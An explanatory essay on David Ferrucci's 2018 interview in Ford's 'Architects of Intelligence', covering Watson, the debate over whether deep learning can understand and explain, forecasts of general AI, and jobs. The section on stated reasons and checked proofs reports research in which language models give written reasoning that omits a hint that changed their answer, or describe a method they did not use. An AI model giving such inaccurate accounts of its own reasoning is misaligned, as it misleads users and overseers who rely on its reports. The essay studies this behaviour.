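# David Ferrucci's 2018 interview in Martin Ford's "Architects of Intelligence"

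## The book, the interview and David Ferrucci's career

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who led the IBM team that built Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with people who work on artificial intelligence. Ferrucci argued that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, is very good at recognizing and controlling things but does not by itself give a machine an understanding that it can explain and that people can correct. He thought researchers already had an idea of how to build a machine with that understanding, and that how soon they could do it depended mostly on investment and engineering. He worried far more about people putting machines in control of things like the power grid than about machines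 forming their own goals. He expected AI to bring a painful transition for workers but guessed that it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

### How Ford made the book

The interview fills pages 405 to 421 of Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ben Renow-Clarke, an editor at the publisher, Packt, proposed the book in late 2017 and, as Ford recalls in the acknowledgments, also edited the individual interviews. Ford held the 23 conversations between February and August 2018, and nearly all of them lasted at least an hour. Professionals transcribed the recordings, Packt's team edited the text for clarity, and each interviewee then had the chance to revise and expand it. The chapter is therefore a considered statement, since Ferrucci could have changed any wording that sounds bold or evasive.

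Ford asked everyone he interviewed about three subjects: the effect of AI on jobs and the economy, the path to human-level AI and when it might arrive, and the risks of AI, from hacking and biased algorithms to machines that escape human control. He called his conversations with Ferrucci, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the inventor Ray Kurzweil the three most interesting in the book on human-level AI.

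Ford also sorted the interviewees, very roughly, by their attitude to deep learning. Some had pioneered it, but he put Ferrucci with the "deep learning agnostics, or perhaps even critics", who accept what the technique has achieved but regard it as one tool among several. "Agnostic" seems the better word for Ferrucci, because he told Ford that his own company used neural networks (p. 415) and he doubted how much they could do alone.

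### The terms, and the state of the art in 2018

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data so that they learn a function from inputs to outputs. A neural network is software loosely modelled on connected brain cells, and each connection has a numerical weight. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, then passes the error back through the layers to adjust the weights slightly. Ford gives the example of many thousands of photographs labelled "Dog" or "No Dog". After training on enough of them, the network can usually classify a new photograph.

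*Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem* (Meyer, 2024) explains that the rule the network has learned exists only as the combined output of all its nodes. It contrasts this with symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write rules and facts in a form they can read. Ferrucci trained in symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1960s until it stalled in the 1990s.

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. General AI, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Ford also calls it human-level AI.

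Large language models were just emerging when Ferrucci spoke. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, while Ford was still conducting interviews, and ChatGPT came more than four years later. The language systems people used were voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, translation programs that were improving quickly, and software that turned raw data into simple news stories. Ferrucci told Ford, on pages 408 and 409, that fluent conversation with a computer about something it had read was "not even close", and that current systems mostly matched text and tracked how often words and phrases occurred. That was a fair description of the products of 2018.

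### From hand-written rules to Watson

In a high-school summer programming class, Ferrucci had an idea that has stayed with him: if he could describe his own reasoning in enough detail, a machine could do it. He took a biology degree, planning to become a doctor as his father wished, but then dropped medicine for graduate study in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. His master's project, COSMOS, was a semantic network that could do limited logical reasoning. A semantic network stores knowledge as concepts joined by links. If one link records that a canary is a bird and another that birds have wings, the program can follow both and conclude that a canary has wings.

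IBM hired Ferrucci in 1985 after some of its researchers saw him present COSMOS. He left about two years later, when the company was cancelling its AI projects, and went back to Rensselaer for a doctorate on non-monotonic reasoning. In standard logic, a conclusion stays proved no matter how many facts one adds. Non-monotonic logics are formal systems that let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion after learning more, as people do in everyday reasoning. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but takes that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

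During the same years he built CARE (Cardiac and Respiratory Expert), a medical expert system. Such programs apply rules that capture specialists' knowledge, and a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can in principle check which rules produced it and dispute one of them. Ferrucci later insisted on machines whose reasoning people can inspect and correct, and his early systems seem to have met that demand within their very narrow limits.

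Ferrucci returned to IBM's research center in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *David Ferrucci*, and built a team that worked on language and automatic question answering. IBM's executives wanted a successor to Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov, and for some years they proposed *Jeopardy!* to people around the company as a challenge. By Ferrucci's account, he was the only person there who thought it could be done.

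### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may respond. A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. A player needs both an answer and a good sense of how likely it is to be right.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports how far IBM was from the level of winning *Jeopardy!* players at the start. Four people had spent six years on the company's existing question-answering system, which got about 33 percent right on the simpler questions of a standard research evaluation. It got 13 percent right on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. Even among the 5 percent of clues on which it was most confident, it was right less than half the time. Past winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right.

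The team's response was to give up on finding one good method. Ferrucci (2013) describes an architecture in which many algorithms, written independently by different researchers, analyzed the same clue from different angles, and statistical machine learning worked out how much weight each deserved. One of the clues the team used as an example reads "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." Watson dealt with it in roughly these steps:

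1. It analyzed the grammar of the clue and picked out the word that gives the type of answer wanted, here "country". It could also split a complicated clue into parts and work on each.
2. It searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no internet connection during play, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 percent of questions the right answer was somewhere in the top 250. If the search missed it, no later step could recover it.
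3. Quick, cheap tests cut the candidates to about 100.
4. It searched again for evidence about each survivor, and more than 50 scoring programs graded what came back. Some counted shared words, others compared logical structure, and others checked dates or geography.
5. It merged duplicates ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe") and combined the scores, using weights learned from old questions with known answers. The result was a ranking and a probability that the top answer was correct.
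6. It weighed that probability against the state of the game and buzzed or stayed silent.

For the clue about Chile, a plain search favored Bolivia because a border dispute had put the two countries in the news together. Argentina, the right answer, ranked higher overall because of its scores for geography, supporting passages and source reliability. Matching words was also not enough for another of the team's examples, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". A passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date contains both names, so "Ford" and "Nixon" score almost the same on shared words. The scorer that compared logical structure separated them by identifying Nixon as the person pardoned.

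A reliable confidence figure lets a system raise its accuracy by choosing which clues to attempt. If a system would get 40 of 100 clues right by answering them all, and its confidence figures are worthless, it will be right about 40 percent of the time however few clues it attempts. If the figures are perfect, attempting only the 50 clues it rates highest will raise its accuracy to 80 percent, because those 50 include all 40 it would get right. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that by 2010 Watson was getting about 85 percent right when it attempted 70 percent of the clues. The team had also spread the work over some 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time for one answer from two hours to between three and five seconds.

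Ferrucci gave rounder figures much later, in a podcast from Unqork, the software company where he now works. He put earlier systems at about 35 percent accuracy on "much simpler questions" and Watson, by the end, at about 75 percent. He also said that when Watson gave a set of answers 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent of them were right. The 75 percent figure is from memory, and Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024) gives the same number as the accuracy a machine needed to win. It is still plausible, since the 2010 results imply accuracy near 70 percent a year before the match. Ferrucci still put the chance of losing the televised game at 25 to 30 percent.

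### The lesson Ferrucci drew

Watson could be right, and could attach a sound probability to its answer, without giving a reason that a person could use. Its developers were able to display a chart of how strongly each kind of evidence favored each candidate. That shows an engineer why Argentina outscored Bolivia, but it is not an argument that someone could follow and dispute. On page 408 of Ford, Ferrucci says the project taught him that "pure statistical approaches" were limited in understanding, by which he meant the ability to produce explanations for their answers. (The printed text asks for "casual" explanations, very probably a slip for "causal".)

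Watson is imperfect evidence for this, because it was not purely statistical. Several of its scorers used logic, geography or dates in ways that a person could check. But nobody could readily turn the last stage into reasons, since it used learned weights to combine a great many scores into one number. Ferrucci was extending the lesson from a mixed system to deep learning, where nearly all the computation depends on learned weights. He had the problem in mind well before he met Ford. In the 2013 article, he described plans for a medical system that would show doctors its evidence, explain how it reached a recommendation and ask them for the facts that would raise its confidence.

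### IBM's Watson business and Ferrucci's own

Ford remarked that IBM had tried to commercialize Watson "with mixed results" and asked whether the trouble had to do with machines that cannot explain themselves. Ferrucci's reply (pp. 418–419) is the most guarded in the chapter. He said that he was "many miles away" from IBM by then, that the company had used Watson as a brand to unite its scattered AI work, and that its success was hard to measure. He did not answer the question about explanation. Gorski (2017), in *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, had already discussed a STAT News investigation that found Watson's cancer work fell far short of IBM's promises. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, but IBM still uses the Watson name for other AI products.

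Ferrucci has since been more forthcoming. On the Unqork podcast, he recalled customers who liked the idea of a system that weighed probabilities but, when they came to deploy it, wanted it to be right 100 percent of the time. He told Life Stories that people had talked about Watson "as something more than it was".

Ferrucci joined the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates in 2013 as director of applied AI. In 2015, in partnership with Bridgewater, he founded Elemental Cognition to build a system that reads, converses and forms an understanding, using neural networks and formal logic together. He held both posts when Ford interviewed him. One of his main claims in the interview was that the arrival of general AI depended a great deal on where investment went. He said that much of it was going to statistical machine learning, and that he was "getting investment for another technology" that he thought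 the field needed (p. 414). He may have been right, and he was open about the fundraising, but as a founder raising money he had an obvious reason to describe the problem as a lack of funds rather than a lack of ideas.

Ferrucci was still chief executive of Elemental Cognition in April 2024. On December 4 of that year, the Center for Global Enterprise (2024) launched the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, a nonprofit headed by Ferrucci that studies reliable and explainable AI for business decisions. Meyer reported the same month that he had left Elemental Cognition. By October 2025 he was chief technology and AI officer at Unqork, which sells large companies a platform for building software without writing code. Landon's *Managed Intelligence* reports that he spoke in that role at Unqork's 2026 conference. Unqork's AI product puts fixed rules between AI agents and a company's core systems,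 so Ferrucci still has a commercial stake in the case he made to Ford.

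## Whether deep learning can understand and explain

Ferrucci divided AI into three abilities (p. 408 of Ford). Perception is recognizing things, such as a voice or a face. Control is doing things, such as steering a drone. Knowing is building a model of how something works and being able to explain, discuss and extend it. He credited deep learning with huge advances in perception and control, and thought only knowing had lagged. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what he meant by understanding.

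### Understanding as a shared model

Ferrucci said that a speaker has a model of something in mind and uses words to get a listener to build a similar one. Everyday sentences are ambiguous and depend on context, so saying a thing once is rarely enough. The listener asks questions and the speaker answers until both are satisfied that their models agree (p. 410). When Ford said that no existing system really understood what a cat is, Ferrucci replied that the two of them could argue about that as well. He wanted what he called a compatible intelligence, a machine that learns, reasons and explains in ways people can follow and correct.

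Ferrucci's best example is his daughter's homework. When she was seven, she was reading a page which said that electricity is energy created in different ways, such as by water flowing over turbines. The book then asked how electricity is produced. Because "produced" means much the same as "created", she could find "created" on the page, copy "by water flowing over turbines" from the same sentence, and be right without knowing what a turbine is. The same method would work equally well on a page about an invented substance and machine.

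A real model of electricity generation has more parts. Moving water pushes the turbine's blades, the turbine turns a shaft, and the shaft spins a magnet near coils of wire, which drives a current through them. If the shaft snapped but the water kept flowing, text matching would still predict electricity because water is flowing over a turbine, while the model would correctly predict none.

The girl told her father that she could copy the phrase but did not understand what electricity was. Ferrucci took that awareness as a sign of intelligence, though he joked that he might be biased. He thought the language systems of 2018 worked more or less as she had at first, but without detecting their lack of understanding. Watson's confidence figure would not have revealed that lack, because it estimated whether an answer was right, and her copied answer was right.

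He also contrasted two ways of arriving at a number (pp. 411–412). One person may look at a series of values and feel that the next is 5, by extending the trend. Another may say that it is 5 and give a reason. Suppose a car park holds 1, 2, 3 and then 4 cars at one-minute intervals. Extending the trend gives 5. Someone who explains that one car arrives every minute also gets 5, but a listener can then object that the car park has only four spaces, and nobody can correct a bare intuition in that way. Ferrucci thought both kinds of thinking were useful, but that giving reasons was much more powerful for communicating and improving an idea.

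### The argument about functions and data

Ford observed that many people thought deep learning would be enough. Ferrucci said he was not a fanatic either way, and made an argument about functions, which are rules that turn an input into an output (pp. 412–413). If weight rises steadily with height, the function is a straight line, weight = *a* × height + *b*, and a computer can estimate *a* and *b* from a modest sample of people. The weather depends on many variables and needs a far more complicated function. Neural networks are powerful because they can find such functions in large volumes of data.

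Ferrucci questioned where the training data would come from. Labeled photographs are enough to train a network to spot cats, and people rarely disagree about the labels. Training a network to understand stories in the same way would take pairs of stories and meanings, which nobody had. Readers disagree about what a novel means, and even when they agree, they do not write the meaning down in enough detail. It was also unknown how many pairs a network would need, or how complicated a function it could learn. He thought people can understand stories because their brains come prewired for the task and because they constantly interact with other people.

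Ferrucci's answer to whether a neural network would succeed if it had all the data was "Maybe", but he said he did not know how to get the information with a neural network "right now". He doubted the methods of 2018 but offered no proof that networks could never understand. He also complained that, even with the data, a network that had learned the right function might give answers whose reasons nobody could explain.

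### The case for letting networks learn it

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the main method of training neural networks, gave Ford the opposing view in the same book. He thought symbolic AI rested on a naive mistake (p. 78). Its supporters saw symbols going in and coming out, and concluded that everything in between must be symbols too. Hinton thought large vectors of neural activity lay in between, which in a computer are long lists of numbers.

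Hinton's experiment from the 1980s shows what he meant (p. 74). He trained a network on facts about a family tree, so that "Charlotte" and "mother" should produce "Victoria", and "Charlotte" and "father" should produce "James". A symbolic program could apply a rule about parents to conclude that Victoria was married to James. Hinton's network could make the same inference without such a rule. It had learned numerical features for each person, and the features for "Charlotte" and "mother" interacted to produce the features for Victoria.

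Hinton also had a different account of how people share knowledge (pp. 85–86). One person cannot give another the strengths of the connections in their brain, and these would be useless in a brain with different wiring. A teacher can instead give examples of inputs and outputs, from which the learner comes to respond in the same way. If communication mostly works this way, two people can understand each other without holding matching models that either could write out, and Ferrucci was asking machines to do something that people seldom do.

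On data, Hinton pointed out that a program can use the next word of a text as the label for the words before it (p. 86). In the sentence "The water turns the turbine", the label for "The water" is "turns", the label for "The water turns" is "the", and so on. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁), the probability it gives to each word *w*ₜ given the earlier ones. Nobody has to label meanings, but a network that has learned something about how turbines work will predict the next word of a physics textbook better than one that has not, so training can reward that knowledge indirectly.

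This answers a good part of Ferrucci's objection. He had asked what data could be used to learn the function that produces human intelligence. Ordinary text is a plausible but incomplete candidate, because people wrote it and in much of it they explain things to each other. But predicting text also rewards a network for reproducing common mistakes, and it doesn't make the network's own workings readable.

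Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Ferrucci on different grounds. He told Ford that language was a sort of by-product of intelligence, noting that orangutans have good models of the world without language (p. 129). Babies learn mostly by watching that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden. LeCun called this self-supervised learning and considered it the main hurdle (pp. 129–130). He accepted that a network needs some built-in structure, and thought the real dispute was over how much (p. 127). His view gives little support to the idea that text alone is enough, since babies learn these things before they can read or speak.

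Hinton conceded that it would be "quite a long time" before large networks reasoned as well as people (p. 88). So he and Ferrucci largely agreed about what networks could not yet do, but disagreed about whether to add logic or wait for better networks.

### Elemental Cognition's hybrid system

Ferrucci chose to add logic and keep neural networks for whatever they could learn efficiently (p. 415). In an undated statement of its aims, Elemental Cognition promised a system that could explain why it believed something and take instruction when it was wrong. One test Ferrucci described to Ford was whether a system that had read a story about soccer could apply its understanding to a lacrosse or basketball game (p. 411).

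*SKATE* (2020) shows one way to divide the work. A neural network reads each sentence of a story and proposes causes and effects in ordinary English. The program puts these into the slots of a rule template, which guides the user toward likely rules for that story. The resulting rule is in a structured form that a person can read and change.

The network learned from a dataset that the company had built, which partly supplies the missing map from stories to meanings. In *GLUCOSE*, Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) had 371 crowd workers explain sentences from 4,881 very short children's stories. In one story, a car turns in front of a boy named Gage, who turns his bike sharply and falls off. For each sentence, the workers filled in up to ten dimensions of causal explanation. Five covered what caused or enabled the event: an earlier event, an emotion or basic drive, a location,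 a possession or any other attribute. The other five covered the same kinds of thing as results of the event. Each explanation had a specific form (the car turned in front of Gage, which caused him to turn his bike) and a general form (in this case, a rule about any vehicle that meets something in its path). The dataset contains about 670,000 specific statements and general rules.

The researchers then tested networks on new stories, and people rated the explanations from 0 to 3. GPT-2, an early language model with no training on the dataset, averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 depending on the dimension. A network of similar size that was trained on the dataset came close to human scores on many dimensions, but it did worse at generalizing. On the last dimension, which covers miscellaneous changes in a thing's properties, it scored 2.5 for specific statements, compared with 3.0 for people, and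 1.7 for general rules, compared with 2.7 for people. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that carefully collected data could help give networks common sense. This was awkward for a strong version of Ferrucci's thesis, because a neural network at his own company was learning causal explanation from examples.

In another paper from the company, *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), including Ferrucci, asked what a reader ought to understand. They complained that researchers designed reading tests by looking for hard questions, and so skipped facts too obvious for anyone to ask about. For stories, they proposed four groups of questions, covering where things are, what happens when, how events cause other events, and what motivates the characters. An answer to a "why" question should compare what happened with an alternative.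 For example, Rover the dog ran inside instead of staying out because it was raining and dogs generally prefer not to get wet.

They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions of this kind about two stories and gave them to XLNet, then a leading language model. It got 37 percent right, while two people averaged 96 percent and random guessing would have scored 15 percent. Each question had at least two versions, and when the researchers gave credit only for getting every version right, XLNet fell to 20 percent and the people to 93. Yet XLNet scored about 82 percent on the standard test that the stories came from. Many of the wrong options borrowed words from the story, so they could mislead a reader who relied on the kind of matching that Ferrucci's daughter had noticed in herself. This was a pilot study with two stories, one model and two human readers, and it is good evidence about the models of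 2019 but little evidence about later ones.

By 2022 the company was building products. Lohr's *One Man's Dream of Fusing A.I. With Common Sense* (2022), in *The New York Times*, described its method as promising but unproven. Both that article and *Elemental Cognition is ready to deploy hybrid AI technology in practical systems* (2022) reported on a project that helped people plan and book round-the-world tickets for the oneworld airline alliance. The task suits a hybrid system because travelers describe what they want loosely, but an itinerary either satisfies the fare rules or does not.

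In April 2024 Ferrucci told Life Stories that his company's vision had turned out to be "right with a vengeance". By then the company's design used large language models to extract knowledge from documents and talk with people, and formal reasoning to solve problems precisely and trace conclusions to their sources. His claim seems half right. Developers now routinely connect language models to exact software such as calculators and databases. But the fluent conversation that Ferrucci had called "not even close" in 2018 came from training neural networks on far more text, and his company then added it to its hybrid design.

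In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods that exploit growing computing power overtook systems built on human knowledge. By that reasoning, such methods will also replace hand-written rules about causes and motives. The history is persuasive about how systems acquire abilities, but it is a weaker argument against using a fixed set of fare rules, which an airline has already written down and which learning should not change.

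### Stories and the limits of knowledge

Current models easily answer questions like the one about the broken shaft, and "text matching" is no longer a fair description of them. Harder tests of the same ability have found weaknesses. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, found that models tended to assume that whatever a story mentioned first was the cause, and relied on general knowledge even when the story contradicted it. Having the model write out an explicit graph of causes usually helped, which supports Ferrucci's view. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted contradictions in stories and asked models to find them. The models struggled regardless of how much reasoning they did, and did worse on longer stories. The models in both studies are well behind those of December 2026, so the results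 are better evidence of what causes errors than of how common they still are.

Models differ widely in how well they recognize what they do not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model could score zero by refusing every question, so a low rate does not show that it knows a lot. Still, Argon's 4 percent suggests that deep learning does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. The test covers missing facts, though, whereas the girl with the homework had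 the correct answer and knew that she did not understand it.

### Stated reasons and checked proofs

Ferrucci's complaint about explanation has held up better than his complaint about understanding. Language models can now generate reasons for almost anything on request, but those may not be the reasons that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent.

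*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. This resembles Ferrucci's example of the number 5, but he did not discuss the case where a model has both an intuition and a reason and the two have little to do with each other.

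People also give inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. So it would be unfair to demand that a machine always report its own workings accurately when people cannot. For many purposes, a listener needs only a reason that stands up to criticism, regardless of how it was produced.

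Mathematics supplies such reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic.

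The proofs are strong evidence for Hinton's view that neural networks can reason, and they came much sooner than he expected. Finding the argument was the hard part, and no one had written it down for a network to copy. Ferrucci can point to Lean, symbolic AI of the kind Hinton dismissed, which lets people trust a proof without trusting the network that wrote it. A proof is also an explanation in Ferrucci's sense, since anyone with the training can check it for a faulty step, though it may not record how the network found the idea.

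Ferrucci told Ford that mathematicians and engineers have unambiguous languages for their work, while ordinary talk depends on context and on what is in the other person's mind (pp. 409–410). Lean can check a proof because someone has stated the theorem exactly, but it cannot check an account of why a character in a novel left home or why a patient's symptoms came back.

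## When general AI will arrive and what happens to jobs

In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Ferrucci said that within three to five years a computer would be able to learn to understand things by itself, "not unlike the way a human mind works". Ford read the line back to him, said it sounded like general AI, and asked whether he really meant it (p. 414).

Ferrucci partly retreated, calling the timeline "very aggressive" and saying he was probably wrong about it. He still thought people could see such a machine "within the next decade or so", and that it would not take 50 or 100 years. By giving a short estimate, he meant that researchers had an idea of how to build the machine and needed to invest in the right approach. He would have given a different figure for something he thought possible but had no idea how to reach.

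That is a sensible reason to expect a shorter wait, but it does not justify a particular number. Ferrucci may have been thinking of Watson, which he said on the Unqork podcast took about 40 people four years. But the Watson team could measure its progress against thousands of old clues with known answers, and nobody had a comparable test of understanding.

Ferrucci seems to have given the same time frame before. According to one account of his talk *AI: A Return to Meaning*, usually dated to 2014, he said that ten people could make a qualitative leap in three to five years toward a system that would build up its knowledge by working with people. The talk may be older, since *Videos*, the catalogue of recordings from the research institute AI2, lists one with that title under November 2013. The two forecasts are not quite the same, because the earlier one was for progress toward such a system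 rather than the system itself, but the time frame was no shorter in the 2018 interview, four or five years later.

### Whether he meant general AI

Ferrucci was predicting the kind of system he had founded Elemental Cognition to build, a hybrid that could read and then explain what it had understood. A quotation on the chapter's first page makes this look like a prediction of general AI, because it gives "AGI" in brackets as what Ferrucci meant when he said "we do know how to do it". In the conversation he said only "it", meaning the machine that learns to understand. When Ford asked directly whether such a system would be human-level AI, Ferrucci said that it would be approaching "what I would call holistic intelligence" (p. 411).

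When Lex Fridman asked about general AI by name on his podcast in October 2019, Ferrucci said that he would be guessing, and that the answer depended on money, talent and how much people wanted it. He settled on "probably closer to a 20-year thing", or about 2039. He also doubted that anyone had much incentive to build it, since businesses pay for machines that perform particular tasks. The two estimates are consistent if he saw general AI as the larger goal, though he may have become more cautious.

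### What the other interviewees expected

Ford asked all 23 interviewees for the year by which general AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined, and the other 18 gave guesses from 2029 to 2200. The mean was 2099, and the median, calculated from the printed list (p. 528), is 2093. Only four people named a year before 2068. Ten of the 18 guesses were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away, which suggests that people were giving hunches in round numbers.

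Ford does not say whether Ferrucci guessed when general AI would arrive. Only two people let Ford print their names beside their guesses: Ray Kurzweil, who gave the earliest date, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gave the latest. Brooks argued that deep learning was one of hundreds of algorithms that a general intelligence would need, and that nobody could predict when the others would start to work (p. 428). Ford noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050, which made his small group unusually pessimistic.

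### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, within Ferrucci's original timeframe of three to five years. It could read and converse, but its explanations were often unreliable. Ferrucci had described something like it to Fridman in 2019, saying that with enough data, people could build a "super parrot" whose language sounded smart but could not stand up to critical questioning.

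He also proposed a test that a super parrot should fail: "can a machine teach you?" The machine would learn about a topic at a person's request and then help that person understand it. Current models do this routinely, and mathematicians are now studying proofs that AI found. By that test, the forecast of "a decade or so" came true early. The progress came from the statistical machine learning that he thought was taking too much of the investment, which was mostly not the route he had in mind.

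General AI is a more demanding standard, and the Remote Labor Index is a useful measure of how far AI still is from it. The index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work and would take professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of over 25 hours per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each.

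An AI agent has to do each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same job, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Eight months later the best rate was about 16 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The same table gave about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

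This is very fast progress in 13 months, but the best model still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects. The projects are also self-contained, so they don't test whether an agent can keep a client for years or notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. The index measures only the finished work, so an agent could score well without being able to explain it, which was the ability Ferrucci cared about most.

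Informed people still disagree about when general AI will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason Patel's view changed. In a debate Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a stricter condition than general AI, because machines have to do the work as well as be capable of it. Even so, Erdil's date is more than 50 years earlier than the median guess in Ford's book, and close to the one Ferrucci gave Fridman.

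In March 2026 Ferrucci said on the Unqork podcast that "no one ever expected it would accelerate this quickly". Most of the people Ford interviewed didn't expect it, but the remark is odd coming from Ferrucci, who had once given a film crew an estimate of three to five years.

### Ferrucci and Ford on jobs

Ferrucci told Ford that the AI revolution would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution (pp. 415–417). Machines would displace some workers, who would have to retrain, and there would be "some pain in that transition". But he did not expect a catastrophe, and he guessed that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, as he thought earlier technologies had. Some of the new jobs would be for engineers, and he saw more room in health care and caregiving, where human contact matters. He called driverless cars inevitable and acknowledged that many people have decent jobs driving, but said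 only that this would "evolve".

He also hoped for what he called thought-partnership, in which a person and a machine reason through a problem together. People could then do more, he said, because they would need less training and skill to find and apply knowledge. For example, a nurse in a village clinic could use such a system to diagnose conditions that once required a specialist. The nurse and the patients would gain, but the specialist would compete with every nurse who had the same software. Thought-partnership could therefore raise employment while lowering the pay of people who spent years acquiring a skill.

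Ferrucci also asked why companies were not paying people for the data they give away, since every interaction with a computer helps make it smarter. His own company had applied the same principle on a small scale when it hired crowd workers to explain children's stories for its neural networks. His point about who creates the value is fair, but the income would be hard to live on, since a billion dollars a year shared among a billion users is one dollar each.

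Ford was more worried. In his introduction (p. 5), he argued that AI would gradually become able to do nearly any routine, predictable task, in offices as well as factories. He thought this would inevitably increase inequality and quite possibly leave some groups of workers unemployed. He had made the case at length in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots*. His argument is strongest against the claim that displaced workers will find new jobs because they did in the past. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices, where there was plenty that machines could not do. If the next machines can also learn the new jobs, that earlier shift is not evidence that workers will find other work.

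Ferrucci came close to granting this at the end of the interview. "For any given task, we can get a machine that does it better," he said, and asked where that would leave people's self-esteem (p. 420). He was talking about identity and did not connect the remark to wages. But it is hard to reconcile with his guess about jobs, because it is not obvious why anyone would hire a person if a machine does every task better.

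Economists have a partial answer: it can make sense to hire people even if computers are better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can draft 100 contracts or handle 20 calls from patients, while a person can do one contract or one call in an hour. The computer could draft five contracts in the time it takes to handle a call, while the person could draft only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the calls to people.

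This explains why people might keep working, but it doesn't mean they could earn a living from it. If computing becomes cheap enough to handle a call for ten cents, nobody will pay a person more than that unless the caller wants a human. So a good deal of Ferrucci's optimism depends on work in which people value human contact for its own sake. Some work like this certainly exists, and he was right to point to caregiving, but he gave no reason to think there would be enough such work for everyone who loses other jobs.

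### Early evidence on employment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll firm. They sorted occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do, then compared employment in the more and less exposed ones for workers of different ages. They adjusted for shocks that affected a whole firm, to avoid blaming AI for a company's general troubles.

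Employment fell by 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it, and pay changed little. Technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic could produce a similar pattern, but the result held when the researchers excluded those companies.

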